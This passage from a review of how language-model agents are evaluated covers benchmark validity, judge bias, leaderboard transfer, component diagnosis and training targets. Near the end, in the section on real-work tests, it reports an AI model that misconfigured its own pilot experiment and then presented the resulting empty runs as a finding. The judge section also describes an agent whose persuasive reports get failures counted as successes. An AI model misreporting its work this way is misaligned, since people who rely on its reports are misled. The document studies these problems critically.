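To test the effect of wording, researchers must decide which versions of a task are equivalent. Austin and colleagues presented their three-option bandit either as a choice between fields on a farm or as a choice between items of clothing to recommend. In the farm version, the fields were named "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". The table shows regret on a scale from 0 to 1.

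| Model and setting | Meaningless codes | Names that fit the rewards | Best and worst names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1 32B, farm | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, farm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Misleading names seem to affect Gemini in the clothing task but not in the farm task, so testing a model in one setting isn't enough to show that it is robust to wording.

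Austin and colleagues are too strict in treating any influence of the names as a departure from sound, reward-driven choice. An agent has good reason to try the productive grassland first, and if it gets 25 there, it has no direct evidence that the desert yields 75. The version with codes measures exploration without prior knowledge. Accurate names also test whether the agent uses what it knows, and swapped names test whether it doubts a plausible label. Each version can be valid for its own purpose, but an average over all three would be hard to interpret.

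The answer format can matter as much as the names. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models 200 pattern puzzles in text, once with eight answer choices and once with none. Without the choices, Grok 4 Fast's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 55.5%, while GPT-5's rose from 54.0% to 60.5%, so Grok went from 15 points ahead to 5 points behind. The 5-point gap could be due to chance, but the 20-point swing probably isn't. But the researchers had turned off Grok's reasoning for these puzzles and left GPT-5's on, so that setting may partly explain the swing.

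### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how well researchers justify their benchmarks. The study started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

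| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses artificial tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses a model as a judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". The researchers make eight recommendations:

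- define what the benchmark measures
- measure only that, and test skills such as formatting separately
- choose tasks that represent the whole range of interest
- state the limits of any reused data
- check whether models saw the questions in training
- compare models with statistical tests
- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the claim that the benchmark is valid

As an example, they apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want a clearer argument before anyone treats the scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. They also note that models do worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

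The percentages describe what the papers report, so a benchmark without a stated justification may still be valid. The reviewers' judgements also varied. When a second person reviewed 46 of the papers, average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released but did not publish at these conferences.

### The hotel-market audit

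In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) audited their own simulation, in which one language model agent sells a hotel room to another. They wanted to know whether two marketplace rules improve the outcome. One rule blocks questions about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other limits the compulsory package to essentials and makes extras such as breakfast or a view optional.

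Let V be what the package is worth to the buyer, p the price, C the seller's cost and o the value of the buyer's best alternative. When a sale takes place:

buyer's gain = V − p − o

seller's profit = p − C

welfare = buyer's gain + seller's profit = V − C − o

The price cancels out of the welfare calculation. If V is $200, C is $120 and o is $30, welfare is $50 at any price the buyer accepts. Cutting the price from $160 to $140 raises the buyer's gain from $10 to $30 and lowers the profit from $40 to $20.

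In the first version of the experiment, the rules appeared to raise welfare for all three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. But the offer format had changed along with the rules. Sellers without the rules could offer only one package at one price, which the buyer accepted or rejected. Sellers with the rules listed extras separately, and a program chose the best combination for the buyer. Zhu and Chang reran the experiment with the same format and choice program for everyone.

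| Model size | Welfare gain, first version | Welfare gain, same format | 95% interval for the same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

For the smallest model, 92% of the apparent gain disappeared. The estimate for the largest model barely changed, so the objection in that case is to the first version's design, not its result. A real marketplace that made extras optional would presumably have to change its offer format too, so the first version could be a reasonable test of the rules and the new format together, but not of the rules alone.

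Zhu and Chang propose four checks before anyone draws a conclusion about a rule from a simulated market.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Do sellers pursue profit more when told to? | Inconclusive |
| Protocol | Do the groups differ only in the rules? | First version invalid, rerun passes |
| Stability | Is the effect larger than the variation between runs? | Inconclusive |
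| Accounting | Do the results include completed sales, both sides' gains and welfare? | Pass |

To check incentives, some sellers were told to press harder for profit. These sellers asked more probing questions but earned an average of 33.8, compared with 57.5 for sellers given the ordinary instruction to be self-interested. The difference could be chance, since there were only three buyers and two runs each, but it leaves open whether the simulation contained any profit-seeking sellers.

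A stability check involved running each condition three more times for the four buyers with the largest gains from the 14-billion-parameter model. Their average gain fell from +229 to +37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Some fall was likely because the largest results in a noisy set tend to be lucky. The new runs could reliably detect only an effect of about 181 or more.

The researchers also replaced the model with two scripted sellers to test whether their measure could detect a real gain. The first seller maximises profit. It already sells all extras worth more to the buyer than they cost, because it can charge for them. The rules raised the buyer's gain by 44.0 and cut profit by 68.5, so welfare fell by 24.5. The second seller forces buyers to take extras worth less than they cost. The rules again raised the buyer's gain by 44.0 but cut profit by only 25.3, so welfare rose by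 18.7. The measure can therefore detect a real improvement. The buyer's gain alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

The audit used one family of small models, with the same model playing both buyer and seller, and the main comparison ran 30 invented buyers once each per condition. The audit doesn't show whether the rules work, and Zhu and Chang don't claim it does. Their checks, especially the comparison with scripts whose behaviour is known, are more widely useful than their estimates.

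### One ability or several

A stronger model might be better at exploration, adaptability and reasoning alike, even though they are named as separate abilities. *Convergent* evidence shows that tests of the same ability agree even when the tasks differ, and *discriminant* evidence shows that tests of different abilities agree less. Suppose researchers measure exploration and adaptability in many agents, testing each ability in both a bandit task and a web shop. The table gives invented correlations for three possible explanations of the scores.

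| Pair of tests | Two separate abilities | Scores depend on the task | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different tasks | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Different abilities, same task | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Different abilities, different tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

*Factor analysis* models such correlations with a few hidden variables, called factors. With a single factor, a test's *loading* is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the last column, every test could have a loading of about 0.84, since 0.84² ≈ 0.7. The factor would then account for about 70% of the variation in scores.

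Results from common benchmarks look much like the last column. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that a single number per model predicts benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis that found a second component, for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

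*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluding eight from the main analysis. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. The benchmarks did distinguish refusing harmful requests from avoiding needless refusals, since models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. BBQ, a test of social bias, seemed to measure the wrong thing, because accuracy on it tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. All the tasks had a single turn, so the study provides no direct evidence about exploration or adaptability.

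A dominant factor isn't necessarily a single ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it partly reflects model size. Across 19 tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. When Kearns added size to the analysis and transformed the scores to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes this more even split to separating size from ability. But the transformed scores gave almost the same split without size in the analysis (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation probably caused most of the change. The number of abilities researchers find can therefore depend on how they scale the scores.

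The correlation between two tests also depends on which models are compared. A sample that ranges from tiny models to leading ones tends to show strong correlations between almost any two tests. *APTBench* (2025) found mostly weak and often negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks. Small samples are unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores in seven models, but 0.02 in 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

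Factor analysis also can't determine what a factor represents. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes starting from a theory of human abilities, in which reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. The theory may not transfer to models, because *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) found that abilities that are similar in people don't necessarily correlate in models.

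Haznitrama and colleagues compared two tests of adaptability, one based on card sorting and the other on switching between tasks. Across ten models, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.24. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.76, so the tests could be measuring unrelated abilities or closely related ones.

Exploration is hard to establish as a general trait even in people. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) gave 236 people three bandit tasks and tested 175 of them again six weeks later. Correlations between tasks for directed exploration were 0.12, 0.17 and 0.39. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* also found very little agreement between behavioural measures of exploration.

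Noise explains part of the disagreement. The two tasks with the 0.39 correlation each had a reliability of about 0.51 over the six weeks. Even if both measured the same trait, that much noise would limit their correlation to about 0.51, so the underlying correlation could be as high as about 0.76 (0.39 / 0.51). With simpler statistical models, Witte and colleagues did find exploration factors common to the tasks. But these factors correlated strongly with working memory, so the tasks may partly measure how well people keep track of results.

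Experiments on the same agent can distinguish abilities that improve together across models. In *AdaExploreBench*, supplying evidence improved agents' choices but forcing them to probe didn't, which supports treating exploration and the use of evidence as distinct parts of performance on that task. The result doesn't show that either ability carries over to other tasks.

### Scores from a model judge

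Some qualities, such as whether an agent's reasoning shows an intent to explore, are hard to score with a fixed rule, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. Agreement between judges can look better than it is. If two judges each approve 90% of runs at random, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A useful measure subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

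For these two judges, κ is 0.

Judges that agree well beyond chance can still make the same mistakes. Because model judges might share biases, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of 300 responses as its main standard and model ratings of all 2,500 as a secondary one.

Suppose agent A succeeds in 50% of runs and agent B in 46%. A judge approves 90% of the successful runs of both. It also wrongly approves 10% of A's failures and 20% of B's, because B writes more persuasive reports. The measured rates are

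A: 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 50.0%

B: 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.2 = 52.2%

B now wrongly ranks first, and more runs would only make that ranking look more certain. To correct the rates, people can check a sample of each agent's runs and estimate s, the share of successes that the judge approves, and f, the share of failures that it approves. The true rate is then (measured rate − f) / (s − f). For B, this gives (0.522 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 46%. A single correction for all agents would not fix the ranking, because the error came from the difference in f between agents.

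Desai and colleagues found signs of such an effect in real benchmarks. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two tests were both graded by a model better predicted that they would rank AI systems similarly than whether they measured the same concept. The model-graded tests also ask for free-form answers, so the judges may not be the only cause.

### Useful for a stated purpose

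Few metrics satisfy every premise perfectly, so it is best to judge validity for each particular use of a score, a principle that Wang and colleagues adopt. For example, a developer can compare suffix failures before and after changing a prompt to see whether the new prompt makes an agent give up on good options too early. The comparison can be sound for that game even if it is weak evidence about exploration in general.

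An imperfect test can also help a developer choose which versions of an agent to inspect first. Suppose 20% of the versions have a serious fault, and the test flags 80% of the faulty versions and 10% of the sound ones. A flagged version is then faulty with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%, compared with about 5% for one that passes. Whether that 5% risk is acceptable depends on how much harm the fault could do.

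This defence doesn't justify a label broader than the evidence supports. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate jailbreak test, after Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge. That supports using AgentHarm to compare how far models comply with harmful requests, but not to choose a model to monitor other agents. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe.

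## Whether metrics guide agent design

A metric can measure what its name suggests and still be a poor guide to building a better agent. Suppose the booking agent often misses cheap flights, and its developer finds that it compares few fares. Telling it to compare more would raise that count, but the extra fares might all be expensive. Similarly, on *AdaExploreBench*, forcing agents to probe more didn't improve their choices.

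Developers use metrics to choose between agents, to locate faults and to set targets for training. Evidence that a metric works for one use doesn't show that it works for the others. Choosing the agent with the better score helps only if that agent also does better on new tasks. Locating a fault is useful only if repairing the blamed part improves the whole agent. A score is a good training target only if raising it through training also improves the results people care about.

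### Whether a ranking carries over to new tasks

*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts performance in other settings. A test with construct validity can lack predictive validity, for example if the ability it measures matters little in the new setting. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity rather than by average score.

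*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which 149 teams registered to build agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. Every agent used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. In the planning track, teams could change only how the agent planned its work. In the execution track, they could change only how it carried out a fixed plan. A public leaderboard scored the entries on 11 scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar types of equipment.

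| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Number of different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the public scores were useful for choosing an entry. The four leading entries whose hidden scores appear in the paper scored between 45 and 64 on the hidden scenarios, all above the average. In execution, the public leader's score fell from 72.7 to 45.5 on the hidden scenarios, and picking an entry at random would have given a better result on average.

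The execution result is still weak evidence that rankings do not carry over. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive. Each scenario is worth about 9 points, so the leader's drop equals a difference of three scenarios.

With so few scenarios, chance would make even a stable ranking look unstable. Suppose the entries' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds a standard deviation of 15 points to each score, about what 11 scenarios scored pass or fail would produce. Real differences then account for 10² / (10² + 15²), or 31%, of the variation in scores. Even if those differences carried over perfectly to the hidden scenarios, the correlation between the two sets of scores would average about 0.31.

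*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes a test of its own position with four conditions. One of them counts a rank correlation below 0.85, on at least two of three kinds of new task, as support. Short, noisy evaluations would meet that condition even if the agents' true order never changed. A fairer test would first measure how well two rankings agree when the scenarios are new but of the same kind, and then how much less they agree when the scenarios are of a different kind.

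The order of the winners also depended on how the organisers combined the scores. They intended semantic similarity to count for 10% of each track's score, but it was measured from 0 to 1 while the other parts were measured from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. Putting it on a 0 to 100 scale would have swapped first and second place. When Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, the official winner came first in 44% of them.

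### A score for individual agents

A rank correlation describes a whole leaderboard. It can't rank the agents on it, because they all share the same correlation. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* therefore proposes a separate score for each agent:

PV = αȲ − βσ − γ IQR

Here Ȳ is the agent's average score on the original tasks, σ is the standard deviation of its rank across three tests with changed tasks, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores on individual tasks. The first test holds back some scenarios from the benchmark, the second leaves out a whole type of equipment, and the third rewords requests or adds irrelevant details. The researchers would choose the weights α, β and γ from data, but they haven't yet tested the score.

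As written, the formula can give a higher score to an agent that is consistently poor on changed tasks. Suppose agent A averages 0.80 on the original tasks and comes tenth in all three tests with changed tasks. Agent B averages 0.78 and comes first, second and third. A's rank never varies, so its σ is 0, while B's is about 1. If the other spreads are equal, any positive α and β put A ahead, although B did better in all three of those tests. An agent's average result on the changed tasks would be a simpler and probably better guide.

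A large fall in scores doesn't necessarily change how agents rank. On PHMForge, a test of agents that predict equipment failures, success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vaguer wording of a machine operator. That drop matters to anyone who plans to use such an agent, but if every agent lost the same 32 points, the original ranking would still identify the best one. To find out whether the ranking changes, researchers have to test several agents on both sets of tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites one such comparison, across six benchmarks, in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

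### Choosing a model for real work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

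The near-tie on the index therefore hid a difference that would matter to Epoch, though one pair of models can't show that the index is a poor guide in general. The gap is also uncertain. An October round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November gap is based on a similar number, and the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points.

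In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. The previous generation showed a similar split. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company choosing a coding agent would do better to use the software engineering scores than the overall index, and better still to test both models on its own code.

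The better of two agents may still not be good enough. In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

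Epoch graded each task separately and found that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try. Epoch therefore dropped that task from the test and now partly automates the step in its daily work. An average score across all the tasks would not have shown which one to automate.

### When repairing the blamed component does harm

A developer who has chosen an agent may want to know which part of it to improve. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied this with an agent for τ-bench's retail tasks. Its four components run in order: a rewriter clarifies the customer's request, a planner works out what the customer needs, a router picks a tool, and a reply writer answers. The researchers examined only the agent's first action in each task.

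A judge model gave each component's output a severity s, from 0 for no error to 0.99. The *failure index* combines the four severities:

F = −Σᵢ ln(1 − sᵢ)

For example, severities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0 give F = 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 + 0 = 1.02. A lower F is better.

To locate the fault, Yoon and Kim replaced one component's output with a stronger model's, reran the later components and measured how far F fell. On 500 tasks with GPT-4o mini, the average fall was 1.02 for the router, 0.82 for the planner, 0.59 for the reply writer and 0.36 for the rewriter. By this measure, the router was the main problem with GPT-4o mini and with two other models.

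They then tried a repair by adding five examples of corrected mistakes to one component's prompt, and ran the agent on separate tasks, 111 for two of the models and 49 for Qwen3-32B. The table shows the change in F and how often the agent picked the right tool.

| Model | Change in F: router repaired | Change in F: rewriter repaired | Right tool: no repair | Router repaired | Rewriter repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
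| GPT-4o mini | +0.24 | −0.19 | 37.8% | 33.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.68 | −0.66 | 44.9% | 24.5% | 44.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 | 42.3% | – | 53.2% |

For two of the three models, repairing the component diagnosed as most at fault made the agent worse. Repairing the rewriter, which was diagnosed as least at fault, gave better results for all three. However, the improvement over the unrepaired agent wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the benefit of repairing the rewriter is less certain than the difference between the two repairs.

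Yoon and Kim suggest that later components adapt to an earlier component's usual mistakes, so correcting those mistakes disrupts them. Two of their results fit this explanation poorly. When they replaced the router's output with the stronger model's, F fell by 2.01 for GPT-4o mini, the largest improvement of any change they tested, so the reply writer evidently worked well with a corrected router. The router also picked the right tool less often after its repair, so at least some of the harm arose before the reply writer ran.

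The five examples may be a simpler explanation. They all showed the router picking the wrong tool, but GPT-4o mini had picked the right one in 97.6% of the 500 tasks used for the diagnosis, so the examples came from only about a dozen failures. In the tasks used to test the repair, the same model picked the right tool only 37.8% of the time. There was little reason to expect examples of a few unusual failures to suit such different tasks.

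A perfect router would probably help a great deal, as the diagnosis indicated, but the diagnosis did not show how much of that benefit a particular repair would deliver. Adding five examples made performance worse, and rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference. A developer therefore needs to test each repair on the component in question, because the size of a fault is a poor guide to how easy it is to fix.

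### A close match that loses revenue

A repair can also improve the metric that guided it without improving the result that matters. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested repairs to a simulated hotel's pricing policy, a table of 9,000 settings that depend on the time, the rooms left and the state of the market. All the settings were the same at the start.

The programs that repaired it received a report comparing its mix of prices with that of a benchmark rule in 12 types of situation. They didn't receive the benchmark's price for any particular situation or any revenue figures. One program was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The others converted the report directly into settings or searched through possible changes.

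The distance between two mixes of prices is

D = Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of decisions in which the two policies charge price a. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 2 for mixes with no price in common. The result depends on which decisions are grouped together. Suppose half of all booking periods are quiet, and the benchmark charges $120 throughout the quiet ones and $160 throughout the busy ones. A policy that does the reverse also charges each price half the time, so the *pooled* distance over all periods is 0. Within each period the distance is 2, the maximum.

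Zhu and Chang measured both distances and a third that compares how the two policies would act in the situations the benchmark encounters. They tested every policy on 5,000 new booking periods.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Pooled distance | Distance within periods | Distance in the benchmark's situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rule | $108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No repair | $102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
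| Language model | $108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Direct conversion | $107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Search guided by the report | $99.70 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| Tree search | $98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model, shuffled report | $94.30 | 0.294 | 0.919 | 1.485 |
| Random search | $93.90 | 0.090 | 0.883 | 0.680 |

Tree search came closer to the benchmark than the language model did, both on the pooled distance and on the distance measured in the benchmark's situations. But it earned almost $10 less per room than the language model, and also less than the policy with no repair. A developer who relied on either distance would have replaced a mediocre policy with a worse one.

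The distance within periods did much better. Ranking the six repairs by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by revenue, except in the last two places. However, the unrepaired policy has the largest distance and still earns more than four of the repairs. The metric could therefore have helped a developer choose among repairs, but not decide whether to make one. Six repairs in one simulation are also too few to show that this distance would work elsewhere.

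The *shuffled* report, used as a control, kept the same format but attached the errors from one type of situation to another. With it, revenue fell to $94.30, though the pooled distance hardly changed. This suggests that the language model needed the correct report to succeed, not just a plausible one. The control used only 200 model calls, compared with 2,500 in the main run, but the smaller budget probably doesn't explain the drop, because about 100 calls with the correct report were enough to reach $105.50.

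The correct report was therefore useful, and most of its value didn't depend on the language model. Direct conversion, which used no search, recovered $5.15 of the $6.00 gap between the unrepaired policy and the benchmark.

### What a training target leaves out

Training puts more pressure on a metric than a single repair does, because it repeatedly adjusts the agent to raise the score. *When Greedy Wins* examined the effects with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They practised on five-option bandits for 50 rounds at a time and then played 64 test games of 300 rounds. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

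- reinforcement learning on the rewards received
- reinforcement learning on the average reward of the chosen option, which removes luck
- reinforcement learning on whether the choice matched UCB's
- fine-tuning on worked examples of UCB's calculations

The table counts suffix failures from round 150, the halfway point.

| Agent | Average reward per round | Best option chosen | Games with a suffix failure |
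|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| 7B, rewards received | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 |
| 7B, average rewards | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 |
| 7B, matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 |
| 7B, worked examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |
| 3B, untrained | 0.43 | 32.7% | 8 |
| 3B, rewards received | 0.69 | 49.1% | 5 |
| 3B, average rewards | 0.75 | 56.9% | 1 |
| 3B, matching UCB | 0.95 | 71.2% | 11 |
| 3B, worked examples | 1.04 | 80.8% | 6 |
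| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 |

Every kind of training raised the 7B model's average reward but also introduced early, lasting failures. The failure counts are small. If training had no effect on failures, a difference as large as six against none would occur about 3% of the time, and one as large as three against none about 24% of the time. But all four results were in the same direction, and the highest average reward came with the most failures.

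The 3B model is an exception to the paper's main conclusion, which doesn't account for it. Before training, it often settled too early, and three of the four methods reduced its failures. Training on average rewards cut them from eight games to one. Whether better average results come with an increase in lasting failures therefore depends on how the model behaved before training.

The 7B model that learned to match UCB shows that training toward a reasonable target can produce a flawed strategy. In the version used here, UCB's bonus for an option is 0.5 × √(ln t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the agent has tried the option. The bonus grows slowly while an option goes untried, so UCB eventually returns to it. In 98% of its written reasoning, the trained model instead used a formula with ln(n + 1) in place of ln t. For an option tried once, UCB's bonus is 0.99 at round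 50 and 1.19 at round 300. With the same factor of 0.5, the model's formula gives 0.42 at both rounds, because its bonus doesn't grow while an option goes untried.

The model could always pick the option with the best average and still earn most of the available reward, because UCB nearly always makes the same choice late in a game. The rare rounds in which UCB returns to a neglected option contribute little to the training score, even though those returns prevent lasting failures.

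Fine-tuning on worked examples had a different weakness. A 7B model trained only on rewards of 0 or 1 learned an algorithm that worked on those rewards, but it made arithmetic errors when rewards were negative. In one set of games with negative rewards, it also showed a severe knowing-doing gap, because 78% of the time it did not pick the option it had calculated to have the highest value.

The researchers also used regret to choose which models to study. They saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the lowest regret. A developer who cares about lasting failures could instead set a limit on them and choose the lowest-regret version within that limit. That might avoid some of the harm without changing the training, but 64 games are too few to enforce a strict limit.

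The trained 7B models are still the better choice for many purposes. Their averages are far above the untrained model's, even with the failed games included. A company that spreads thousands of small decisions over many separate games would gain from the training. But a hospital that uses an agent to choose between treatments over one long period might not accept a 9% chance of permanently abandoning the best one.

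### Metrics that led to better agents

Decision metrics can still be useful to developers. When Park and colleagues gave their agents a better memory, exploration errors fell and success rose.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes a similar case in an industrial agent. An audit found that 35.5% of the agent's runs included unnecessary calls to an expensive forecasting tool, nearly all of them in tasks outside the tool's field. The developers let the agent skip the tool when another component's confidence was high enough. The share of correct results rose from 13.0% to 30.4%, and the share of runs with hallucinations fell from 93.5% to 35.6%.

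The improvement in correct results is somewhat uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 6 and 14 correct results in 46 runs, a difference of about two standard errors. The developers also tried several confidence thresholds and kept the best, which may have exaggerated the improvement. The fall in hallucinations is too large for either problem to explain easily.

In both cases the metric measured a specific kind of wasted action, and the developers could change the harness to prevent it. They also checked that success rose as the metric improved.

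Even so, these cases don't show that the metric was necessary, because a developer who tried a better memory without measuring exploration errors would have seen the same rise in success.

### An experiment to test the guidance

Testing whether a metric guides design requires comparing the repairs it suggests with repairs chosen in other ways. Yoon and Kim's results allow a small comparison of this kind, because they applied the same repair to each of the four components in two models. For both models, picking a component at random would have been better on average than repairing the one diagnosed as faulty. Random choice would have changed F by almost nothing on average for GPT-4o mini and by −0.14 for Llama 4 Scout, while repairing the diagnosed component changed it by +0.24 and −0.01, respectively.

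The hotel study suggests the opposite, since the language model with the correct report did far better than random search. When Zhu and Chang let revenue influence the final selection, they got the same policy as when they used distance alone. But all the candidates came from a program that already had the report, so this result doesn't show what a search based only on revenue would have found.

A full experiment could start with about 60 agents that differ in model and harness, and offer each the same six repairs. These might include a summary of past observations, a better search tool and corrected examples for one component. For every agent, the researchers would choose a repair in four ways:

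- by the metric, using a rule written down beforehand that links each diagnosis to a repair
- by success rate, trying all six repairs on practice tasks and keeping the best
- at random
- by the metric again, but with another agent's diagnosis in place of the agent's own

The last method is equivalent to the shuffled report. The researchers should give the metric and the success rate the same number of practice runs, because otherwise the method with more runs has an advantage. They would then test each repaired agent on tasks that were not used to make the choice, including some of an unfamiliar kind, and record success, cost and serious errors.

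Choosing a repair by its success rate is a strong alternative to using a decision-making metric, but it needs many runs. With 300 practice runs, each of the six repairs gets 50. At success rates near 50%, the difference between two repairs then has a standard error of 10 points. A repair that is really 5 points better than another would show a higher success rate only about 69% of the time. A metric that identifies the right repair after fewer runs could do better, even if it measures the ability it is named for imperfectly.

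The number of agents matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the metric's advantage over the success rate varies between agents with a standard deviation of 8 points. A study would then need about 56 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 3 points. Few studies of decision metrics have tested even half that many.

If repairs chosen using the metric work better than random ones but only as well as those chosen using success rate, the metric is worth using where it is cheaper or quicker to measure. If repairs based on another agent's diagnosis work as well as those based on the agent's own, the benefit comes from repairs that help almost any agent, and a developer could apply them without measuring anything first.
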